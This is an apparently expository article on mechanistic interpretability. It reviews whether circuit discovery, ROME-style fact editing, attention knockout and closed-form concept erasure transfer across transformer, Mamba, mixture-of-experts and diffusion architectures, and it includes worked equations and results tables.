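The swap also gives a hint about the algorithm. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time. Some earlier layer must therefore mark repeated names, as GPT-2's duplicate-token heads do. Nobody has shown that Mamba then suppresses the repeated names and copies the remaining one.

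### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes many separate patches, so researchers have automated the process. One such method, ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and dropping those that hardly matter. It needs a run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from derivatives. For a connection from layer $i$ to layer $j$,

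$$\text{effect}(i \to j) \approx \big(o_i^{\text{corrupted}} - o_i\big) \cdot \nabla_{x_j} M,$$

where $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $x_j$ is the input to layer $j$, and $M$ is the score on the task. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes one number in the output by 0.5, and the score falls by 2 for each unit by which that number rises. The estimated effect is −1. The estimate is less accurate when the score doesn't change in a straight line, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the derivatives over several partial patches.

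To adapt this to Mamba, the researchers used whole layers in place of heads, which gives 1,225 possible connections among the embedding, 48 layers and the output. They kept the smallest set of connections that preserved 85% accuracy, then ran ACDC on that set with finer parts, such as the separate weights of each convolution. The resulting circuit scored 88% on new prompts and again showed names shifting by one token at layer 39.

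The discovery procedure therefore transferred to a recurrent model with some adaptation, but it produced a circuit diagram without explaining most of the connections. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open how information moves between tokens before layer 39 and how later layers turn layer 39's output into a name.

### The same task in three transformers

A circuit can also change between models that all have attention heads. Xu (2026, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*) looked for GPT-2's head types in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. All three rank the indirect object above the subject on at least 99.6% of prompts.

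Xu picked candidate heads by their attention patterns. A name-mover candidate, for example, attends from the last token to the indirect object more than to the subject. Xu then replaced the chosen heads' outputs with their averages and measured how often the model's top prediction was still right. For the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates, Xu repeated the test with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

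| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads in the same layers | +2.7 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| Five S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads in the same layers | −4.4 | −6.6 | −10.6 |

The most important type of head differs by model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the recipe carries over between models but the circuit doesn't.

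The circuits do have different components, but these numbers exaggerate how much their algorithms differ. In GPT-2 small, removing every name mover reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads compensated. A removal test like Xu's could therefore have missed the name movers even in GPT-2 small, where they were first named. Pythia may have backups too. Removing its name-mover candidates alone slightly helped, but removing them together with the S-inhibition candidates cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model favor the subject.

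The result also depends on the score used. Removing the S-inhibition candidates from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so S-inhibition heads matter in OLMoE too by the measure the GPT-2 study used. Accuracy is a poor guide to OLMoE because words that aren't names outrank both names on about 41% of prompts. This may be why removing its previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points, although Xu doesn't test that.

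Pythia's 82-point drop is the largest effect, but the ten-draw comparison doesn't cover previous-token heads. These heads start in layer 1, and Xu's other tests show that removing heads from the earliest layers can do a lot of damage whichever heads are removed. In OLMo, removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered performance by an average of 57.5 points at continuing sequences such as the days of the week.

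### Other tasks in the same three models

Xu repeated the experiment on three more tasks, and the results again varied by model. One task was to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In Pythia, intervening on five heads that attend to the first year's last two digits lowered accuracy by 69 points, while intervening on random heads had no effect. Intervening on the equivalent five heads in OLMo reduced its margin but barely changed its accuracy.

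A head's attention pattern can also be misleading about what the head does. In another task, the model reads where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. Removing the five Pythia heads whose attention patterns best suited the task raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, whatever that token is, and their output seems to have interfered with the answer.

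Xu says that no two of the 12 task-model combinations share the same most important heads at the same effect size. This is a weak test because effect sizes will nearly always differ. When only the type of head is compared, previous-token heads mattered most in five of the 12 combinations, including three of the four in OLMoE. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may rely on such heads in general, but results from one such model aren't enough to establish this.

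### Different heads from the same architecture

These three models differ in training data as well as architecture, and changing the training alone can change the circuit. Xu reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 can't do the indirect-object task and prefers the right name only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% in GPT-2 small. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lists its GPT-2 as a version trained on a different collection of web text. If Xu used the same model in both papers, a model with GPT-2 small's design can lack the ability.

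In the companion paper, Xu trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter transformer on simple stories, some of which contained a planted code word. The copies differed only in their random seeds. All six learned to recall the code word, but each used different heads. In one copy, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. A circuit's list of components can fail to transfer even when the architecture, data and task are the same, so its failure to transfer to Mamba is weak evidence that recurrence is the cause.

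The search itself worked on every copy. Xu also found a group of three to six induction heads in every model tested, from the 51-million-parameter transformer to OLMoE, and reports that each model needs its group for induction. But the three larger models scored only 1% to 5% on the synthetic induction test before any heads were removed, so removing them could not lower accuracy much.

### Does the algorithm carry over?

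There is better evidence that algorithms transfer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits through training in models with up to 12 billion parameters. It reports that the circuits' algorithms often stay stable while their individual components change, including for the indirect-object task. Name-mover heads also appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes.

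S-inhibition seems to recur too. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) followed 15 training runs in two model families and found that S-inhibition heads end up contributing 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as name movers. Earlier in training, accuracy dips below chance. During this dip in Pythia-160M, a probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a name had appeared before, although the model answered only 41% of prompts correctly. A probe on the untrained network already scored about 89%. Replacing the repeated name with a new one improved the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and worsened it by 4.13 after the model recovered. Repeating a name apparently makes the models more likely to predict it at first and less likely to later.

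Transformers can solve indirect object identification with algorithms other than GPT-2's. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. A two-layer, one-head model did about as well as one with several heads. The size of GPT-2's circuit may depend more on what else the model learned than on the task.

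Induction is the clearest case of an algorithm appearing in a different architecture. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied how a 130-million-parameter Mamba continues the sequence A B … A with B. One layer at a time, they replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with the state from a run that had a different token in place of B. Layer 17 had the largest effect, layer 20 had a weaker one, and the other 22 layers hardly mattered.

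In layer 17, the crucial information entered the state one token after B. Patching the convolution's inputs showed that both A and B contributed to it at that position. The convolution thus joins the two neighbouring tokens, as a previous-token head does in a transformer, and the state carries the pair forward until A appears again.

The researchers conclude that both architectures implement the same induction algorithm. Their experiments support this for the first half of the algorithm, where the model joins A to B and stores the pair. The experiments don't show how the model uses the second A to select B from everything else in the state, which is the matching step that defines an induction head. The researchers also note that their comparison is qualitative.

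Information enters the recurrent state one token late both in this model during induction and in the larger Mamba that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied on the indirect-object task. Transformers have no equivalent of this delay.

### Do a transformer and Mamba share features?

Wang and colleagues also compared their Mamba with a transformer, Pythia-160M, without naming any components. Matching individual neurons doesn't work well, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They instead used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split an activation into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For an activation $x$,

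$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ close to $x$ while penalising the sum of the strengths. Suppose an activation is (2, 2). The autoencoder could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths of 2 each, at a penalty of 4. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) would need a strength of only 2.83, so training favours it.

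The researchers trained one autoencoder with 24,576 features for each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models. For each Pythia feature they found the Mamba feature whose strength rose and fell most closely with it:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^{\text{Pythia}}, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big).$$

A correlation of 1 means that two features vary together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Pythia's features had an average best match of 0.74 in Mamba. The average was 0.76 in a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 when the researchers retrained only the autoencoders on the same Pythia. So changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Matching neurons directly between Pythia and Mamba gave almost no similarity.

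Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature at layer 4 of Pythia usually matched one near layer 8 of Mamba. The researchers repeated the comparison with RWKV and report that it supports the same conclusions.

The correlations of 0.74 and 0.76 may be less similar than they look. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba, which has twice as many layers, but only about 295,000 in the second Pythia. Searching more candidates tends to produce a higher maximum, although the near-zero result for neurons suggests that searching alone can't produce high correlations.

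Many of the best matches are also between simple features, and the pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Both models were trained on the same text with the same tokeniser, so they should share these features even if their more complex processing differs. Features that respond to broader themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and matches below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. The researchers attribute some of the lower scores to pairs of features that respond to the same theme but with different strengths on each example.

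The experiment measures what features respond to, but not the effect of changing them. Two models could have matching features for repeated names while one uses them to avoid a name and the other to repeat it, as the indirect-object models did at different stages of training.

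## Does editing a fact at a located layer work outside transformers?

Editing a fact at a located layer works in Mamba and, with additions to the method, in mixture-of-experts models. This counts against the pattern that directions carry over to new architectures and edits to specific components don't. ROME changes one weight matrix in one layer, but researchers had it working in Mamba within months of that model's release. The edit probably carries over because it depends much less on the specific component than its description suggests. Masked diffusion models may be a harder case, even though they are transformers.

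### How ROME finds and changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. The first run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saves every activation. The second adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation:

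$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues call this region the early site. They also found a late site in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about a subject once the model has read its whole name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

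ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one such MLP as a linear memory. The matrix's input is a key $k$ that represents the subject, and its output $Wk$ is a value that represents what the model knows about it. Storing a new fact means making the subject's key $k_*$ produce a new value $v_*$ while disturbing other keys as little as possible. This least-squares problem has an exact solution:

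$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. They computed $k_*$ by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. They used gradient descent to find $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer without much change to its predictions after "[subject] is a".

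Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, the key is (1, 1), the wanted output is (3, 2), and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The current output is (1, 2), so the output has to move by (2, 0). Dividing by $k_*^\top k_* = 2$ gives (1, 0), and the change to the weights is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 2). The key (1, −1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its output stays the same. The key (1, 0) overlaps with the edited key, so its output shifts half as much as the output for (1, 1). This is how an edit can damage a neighbouring fact. $C$ reduces this damage. If ordinary keys vary much more along the first axis, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$, the top row of the change to the matrix becomes (0.2, 1.8), and the output for (1, 0) shifts only a tenth as much as the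 output for (1, 1).

### ROME in Mamba

Mamba has no MLPs, so it has no exact counterpart of the matrix that ROME edits. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested whether tracing and editing still work, comparing Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of about the same size.

For tracing, they swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise. They changed "Michael Jordan professionally played" to a prompt about Pelé, then restored activations from the Jordan prompt one at a time to see which brought back "basketball". Over 400 facts, Mamba showed the same two sites as GPT-2, an early one at the subject's last token and a late one at the end of the prompt.

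The parts of the Mamba block did not divide the work as cleanly. In the Mamba block, the matrix $W_a$ feeds the convolution and the state update, whose output is $s$, and $W_g$ produces the gate $g$. A third matrix, $W_o$, writes their product to the stream:

$$o = W_o\,(s \odot g),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Restoring $s$ mattered only at the late site, as restoring attention outputs does in GPT models. But no part mattered strongly at the early site alone. The gate came closest, with weak effects, while in Pythia the MLPs have a clear effect at the early site and not at the late one. So a researcher who followed the original logic, tracing first and then editing the specialised part, would have found no such part to edit.

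Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore applied ROME to each of the three matrices at every layer. They used the first 2,000 examples of CounterFact, a set of false facts to insert, such as one that makes Emmanuel Macron the president of England. An edit gets credit on three tests:

- the new answer becomes more likely than the old one;
- the same happens when the question is reworded;
- similar subjects keep their own answers.

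The final score is the harmonic mean of the three rates, which is low if any one of them is low. Edits to any of the three matrices scored well over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to $W_o$ worked best overall. Scores for $W_g$ and $W_o$ fell after about layer 43 of Mamba-2.8B's 64. Early-layer edits to $W_a$ carried over poorly to reworded questions, and edits to $W_g$ failed abruptly at some middle layers.

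The first test is lenient, since the new answer can beat the old one without being the model's top prediction, but the researchers ran the same tests on Pythia. The results support procedure transfer, because the procedure works when rerun on a new architecture. They also support some transfer of findings. Besides testing the two sites, the researchers tested whether a linear map fitted on five examples could replace the model's computation from subject to answer. It succeeded for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers.

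### Does the edit depend on the location?

If three matrices with different functions can each hold a new fact, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited matrix held the old one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found this in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter transformer. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they traced the MLP layers, edited the fact at several layers, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing found a larger effect.

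The tracing effect was a poor predictor of whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layers 4 to 9 changed them.

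Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing task that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in edit success. The link between tracing and edit success was also near zero for other editing methods, a second dataset, and GPT-2 XL.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably separates the last layer from the rest. The figure is therefore weak evidence that location matters a great deal. Meng and colleagues came close to predicting this in the original study when they conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. Tracing did identify the right token, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other positions.

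Rewriting the formula shows why ROME might tolerate a change of architecture. For any key $k$, the edited matrix gives

$$\hat W k = Wk + \beta(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \beta(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k}{(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*}.$$

The second term adds a fixed vector, scaled by the dot product $\beta(k)$. In the worked example, the vector is (2, 0), and $\beta$ is 1 for the edited key, 0 for (1, −1) and 0.5 for (1, 0). In effect, ROME puts a probe for the subject and a steering vector for the new answer into the weights. It finds the steering vector by optimisation, whereas a contrastive direction is computed from averages.

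The edit therefore needs a matrix whose input identifies the subject and whose output reaches the residual stream before later tokens collect the subject's information. A transformer's MLP has such a matrix, and so does a Mamba block ($W_o$). Tracing in Mamba also predicts the limit at about layer 43. Up to layer 46, the residual stream matters mainly at the subject's last token. After that, it matters at the end of the prompt, so an edit at the subject's token comes too late.

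ROME is still a mechanism-level method, but its success in Mamba is weak evidence that Mamba recalls facts by the same mechanism as GPT-2. The edit may carry over because it never depended on finding where the old fact was stored. Hase and colleagues didn't test Mamba, so this is an inference. The Mamba results fit it, since tracing made the gate look like the natural place to edit, but editing $W_o$ worked better.

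### Editing facts in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer has many memories in place of one. Its output is

$$y = \sum_j g_j\,W_j\,k_j,$$

where each expert $j$ has its own matrix and key, and the router's weight $g_j$ is zero for experts it doesn't pick. If an editor changes only one expert whose weight is 0.25, the change must be four times as large to have the same effect, and it does nothing when the router picks other experts. Changing all the experts together means solving for 128 matrices at once in Qwen3-30B. An edit in one layer can also alter which experts later layers use, the same problem that ordinary steering vectors caused in these models.

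*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves for one expert's change at a time and repeats until the solutions converge. It also restricts each change to directions that the expert's keys hardly use on a set of texts where the model's behaviour should stay the same. The edit therefore has little effect on those keys, as with (1, −1) in the worked example. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B, the experts that the router picked had an 87% to 90% overlap with those it picked before. The overlap was about 73% without the restriction and 24% to 31% after ordinary fine-tuning.

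*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) adapts MEMIT, ROME's successor, which edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The researchers used an algebraic identity to solve for all experts together by inverting a matrix with one row per edited fact. This direct version did worse than MoEEdit, so they built a second method, MoTE, which limits the change to patterns that the experts' existing weights share. The table gives their results after 1,000 CounterFact edits, as percentages.

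| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Direct version | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
| | MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| | MoEEdit | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Direct version | 89.3 | 40.6 | 81.7 |
| | MoTE | 94.6 | 37.6 | 81.9 |
| | MoEEdit | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Direct version | 82.3 | 54.4 | 81.3 |
| | MoTE | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 |
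| | MoEEdit | 93.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 |

Before editing, the models scored 12% to 15% on the edited prompts and 84% to 86% on neighbouring facts. So even the direct version inserts most of the new facts without much damage to the others, and its main weakness is with reworded prompts. It differs from MEMIT in that, to save time, it solves for the change at the top edited layer and reuses the solution lower down, whereas MEMIT computes new keys at each layer. MoTE takes the same shortcut and handles rewording better in the two Qwen models, but it preserves neighbouring facts less well.

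GPT-OSS is the clearest failure. All three methods changed the answer to the edited prompt, but they changed the answers to only about 40% of the reworded prompts. Gu and colleagues got 44% with their own method. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 58%, but the score on neighbouring facts fell to 56%. On another dataset of edited facts, MoEEdit did better on GPT-OSS's reworded questions, with 59% in one study and 68% in the other. The mixture-of-experts design can't fully explain the failure, because MoEEdit handled at least 79% of the reworded prompts in both Qwen models. These comparisons include no ordinary transformer, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from the experts.

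### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models have the MLPs that ROME was designed for, but their keys behave differently. An ordinary language model is causal, so later words don't affect the activation at "Needle". That activation is the same in "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle stands in the city of", so one key works for both. Earlier words can change the activation, which is why ROME averages over random prefixes.

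In a diffusion model, the state at "Needle" also depends on the words after it and on which positions are still masked. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that existing methods fit an edit to one such state and implicitly assume that the model will be in the same state when it answers. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an edit fitted to one sentence has only a weak effect on rewordings and on reversed questions, such as one that gives the city and asks for the landmark. In the formula above, those questions produce keys with $\beta$ well below 1.

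The proposed remedy still edits located parts. It rewrites MLPs in the first eight layers and leaves attention unchanged. It fits the edit to many partly masked versions of the same statement so that the edit covers more of the keys the model will use.

This difficulty fits a speculation by Sen Sharma and colleagues that factual recall concentrates at the subject's last token because the model reads text from beginning to end. The end of the name is the first point at which the model can recognise the subject. If they are right, Mamba is closer to GPT-2 for fact editing than a diffusion transformer is, although the diffusion transformer has more components in common with GPT-2.

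### Blocking information between tokens

Attention knockout depends on the architecture more than ROME does. Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find out which tokens a transformer uses to recall a fact, and at which layers. The researcher sets the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity at a few neighbouring layers, so the later token can't attend to the earlier one. If the right answer becomes less likely, that connection carried information the model needed.

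Mamba has no attention scores, but its state update is linear, so one can calculate how much the input at token $k$ contributes to the output at a later token $q$:

$$C_q\,A_q A_{q-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\,B_k\,c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the input to the state update. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting this contribution, but Mamba could often still refer to the blocked token.

The information leaked through the convolution, because removing $c_k$ leaves traces of token $k$ in $c_{k+1}$, $c_{k+2}$ and $c_{k+3}$. Those traces are hard to subtract because a nonlinear function follows the convolution. If that function were squaring and the convolution had added 1 from one token to 2 from another, the result would be 9, which doesn't split into separate shares for the two tokens. The leak could be large, because names in the indirect-object task enter Mamba's state one token late.

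So they blocked a token's information from reaching any later token by replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, across a window of 10 layers. On 700 facts, blocking the tokens outside the subject in the early-middle layers cut the right answer's probability by up to half. Blocking the subject had the most effect in the early layers, where the model combines the tokens of a multi-token name, and again at layers 43 to 48, where the subject's information moves to later tokens. Both patterns resemble what Geva and colleagues saw in GPT models. But this cruder block also changes the tokens in between, so it can't isolate the information that passes directly to the final token.

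Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, dispute that blocking single connections is too difficult. They set one token's contribution to another to zero in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, usually over nine layers, and tested 672 facts that all the models knew. Cutting the connection from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in every Mamba model, as it did in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

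Both groups can be right because they were looking for different results. Sen Sharma and colleagues wanted the knockout to make the blocked token unreachable, and it didn't. Endy and colleagues looked for a drop in probability, which shows that the state update carries useful information even if some still gets past the block. This matters more when a knockout has no effect, because the convolution could have carried the information instead. Endy and colleagues list the convolution among the operations their method can't explain.

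Other connections differed between the architectures. GPT-2 relied on the first token of the prompt, unlike the Mamba models. Information from the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", reached the last token in GPT-2's early layers but mainly in the later layers of the Mamba models. That seems to conflict with the early effect of non-subject tokens that Sen Sharma and colleagues found. But their method blocked information from those words to all later tokens, so the relation may reach intermediate tokens early and the last token only later.

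One result suggests that the knockout does more than remove information. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in Mamba-1's final nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain why.

They also developed a knockout that blocks channels according to how quickly they lose information, which has no direct equivalent in transformer attention. Each channel of a Mamba layer has a learned decay rate, so some channels hold information for many tokens and others lose it quickly. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the channels between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect.

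## Why did cross-attention edits of image generators break?

Cross-attention edits broke because newer image generators no longer pass the prompt to every layer as a fixed set of vectors. The edits rewrite the matrices that process those vectors, and computing the new matrices requires knowing their inputs in advance. In Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, the inputs change from layer to layer and depend on the unfinished image. Researchers have since moved one such edit to the point where text enters Flux. It still removes named characters almost completely but does much worse on broad concepts such as nudity. Activation steering also had to be applied at a new location, but it removed more nudity than the edit in a study that tested both.

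### How Stable Diffusion 1 takes in text

Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove some of it at each of several steps until an image remains. In Stable Diffusion 1, a text encoder called CLIP first turns the prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers, one per token position. The network that removes the noise reads these vectors in its cross-attention layers. For text vectors $c_i$ and a query $q$ from one part of the image,

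$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i(q \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

CLIP runs once per prompt, so every cross-attention layer receives the same vectors at every denoising step. The network has no other access to the prompt. If $W_k$ and $W_v$ mapped an artist's name to the same keys and values as the word "art", the two would have the same effect on the rest of the network.

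### The closed-form edit

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, turned this into a least-squares problem. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to erase, each with a replacement $c_i^*$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. For each key or value matrix it solves

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2.$$

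The first term gives each erased concept the output of its replacement, and the second keeps the preserved concepts' outputs as they were. Because the text encoder supplies every $c$ before the edit begins, $W$ is the only unknown. The objective is then quadratic in $W$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_E c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_P c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_i c_i^\top + \sum_P c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

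The edit generates no images and needs no training, and it takes less than a minute.

Suppose text vectors have two numbers and $W^{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix. The artist to erase is (1, 1), and the replacement, "art", is (1, 0), which is also on the preserve list. The two brackets and the result are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

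The new matrix maps the artist to (1, 0) and leaves "art" unchanged. But it also maps (0, 1), a concept on neither list, to (0, 0). Like fact edits, this edit damages unlisted concepts that overlap with the erased one.

With real 768-number vectors, a short list of concepts doesn't determine $W$, because the second bracket has no inverse. *EMPTY SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) includes a third term in the objective, $\lambda\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|^2$, which guarantees an inverse and discourages large changes.

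The rank-one fact edit solves a similar problem but has to estimate its input vector, while UCE takes its input vectors directly from the text encoder.

UCE could erase 100 artists from Stable Diffusion with little damage to the model, but erasing 500 wrecked it. Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists, preserved the rest, and tested the edited model on ordinary captions. They used the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and FID, which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set (lower is closer). Erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIP score from 31.32 to 30.08 and raised FID from 14.49 to 15.09. Erasing 500 lowered the CLIP score to 21.06 and raised FID to 72.40.

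### Closed-form edits weakened before cross-attention disappeared

Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor, still has cross-attention, but Novello and Tonello found that closed-form edits already work less well on it, particularly on artistic styles and nudity. After a UCE edit to erase Van Gogh's style, a CLIP-based classifier still detected the style in 86% of images, down from 100% before the edit.

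One proposed cause is the growth in key and value parameters, from 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL. The proposed remedy adds a penalty that sets most entries of the matrices to zero. Recognition of Van Gogh's style fell to 72%, but recognition of Picasso's, which the edit was supposed to leave alone, fell from 100% to 58%. Parameter growth is a plausible cause, but its effect is hard to isolate because the XL model also uses a second text encoder. Some of the trouble with closed-form edits on Flux, a 12-billion-parameter model, may also come from its size rather than from how it handles text.

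### What joint attention changes

Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the older network with a transformer. In Flux, the T5 text encoder produces a vector for each token, and CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole prompt. The model combines the summary vector with the denoising step and uses the result to adjust the computation in every block.

Flux's first 19 blocks are double-stream blocks. Text tokens and image tokens each have their own residual stream and their own weight matrices, but they share one attention operation:

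$$Q = [Q_{\text{text}}, Q_{\text{image}}], \qquad K = [K_{\text{text}}, K_{\text{image}}], \qquad V = [V_{\text{text}}, V_{\text{image}}].$$

Image tokens can therefore draw on the text, as in cross-attention, but text tokens can also draw on the image and on each other. With $X_t^\ell$ for the text stream entering block $\ell$, $X_i^\ell$ for the image stream and $e_\tau$ for the vector that carries the denoising step and prompt summary, each block updates the text by

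$$X_t^{\ell+1} = X_t^\ell + R_\ell(X_t^\ell, X_i^\ell; e_\tau).$$

The remaining blocks are single-stream blocks, which join the two sets of tokens into one sequence and process them with the same weights.

In Stable Diffusion 1, the key for "Snoopy" in the tenth cross-attention layer is $W_k c$, and the text embedding $c$ is known before generation starts. In Flux, the key in the tenth block is $W_k X_t^{10}$, which depends on the nine earlier blocks, the current state of the image and the denoising step, so there is no single vector to put into the UCE objective. Editing one block would also change the text stream that reaches the next, so researchers could no longer solve for each matrix separately.

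The papers explain the failure differently. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, say the older methods target cross-attention layers, which Flux doesn't have. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, say UCE can't edit Flux's inner blocks because their attention depends on the output of earlier blocks rather than directly on the prompt.

The second diagnosis is more precise. Flux's double-stream blocks have key and value matrices for text alone, and Fan and colleagues fine-tune some of them. So the matrices are still there to edit, but their input is no longer fixed. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) fits this reading, since it counts UCE as usable on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. It contrasts UCE with MACE, an erasure method that needs a diffusion model's denoising schedule and so can't be applied to generators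 that produce an image token by token.

T5 also makes concepts harder to erase. Fan and colleagues compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 other vocabulary entries and found that the closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". If the vector for "naked" hardly overlaps with the one for "nude", erasing "nude" at T5's output will have little effect on "naked".

### Older erasure methods on Flux

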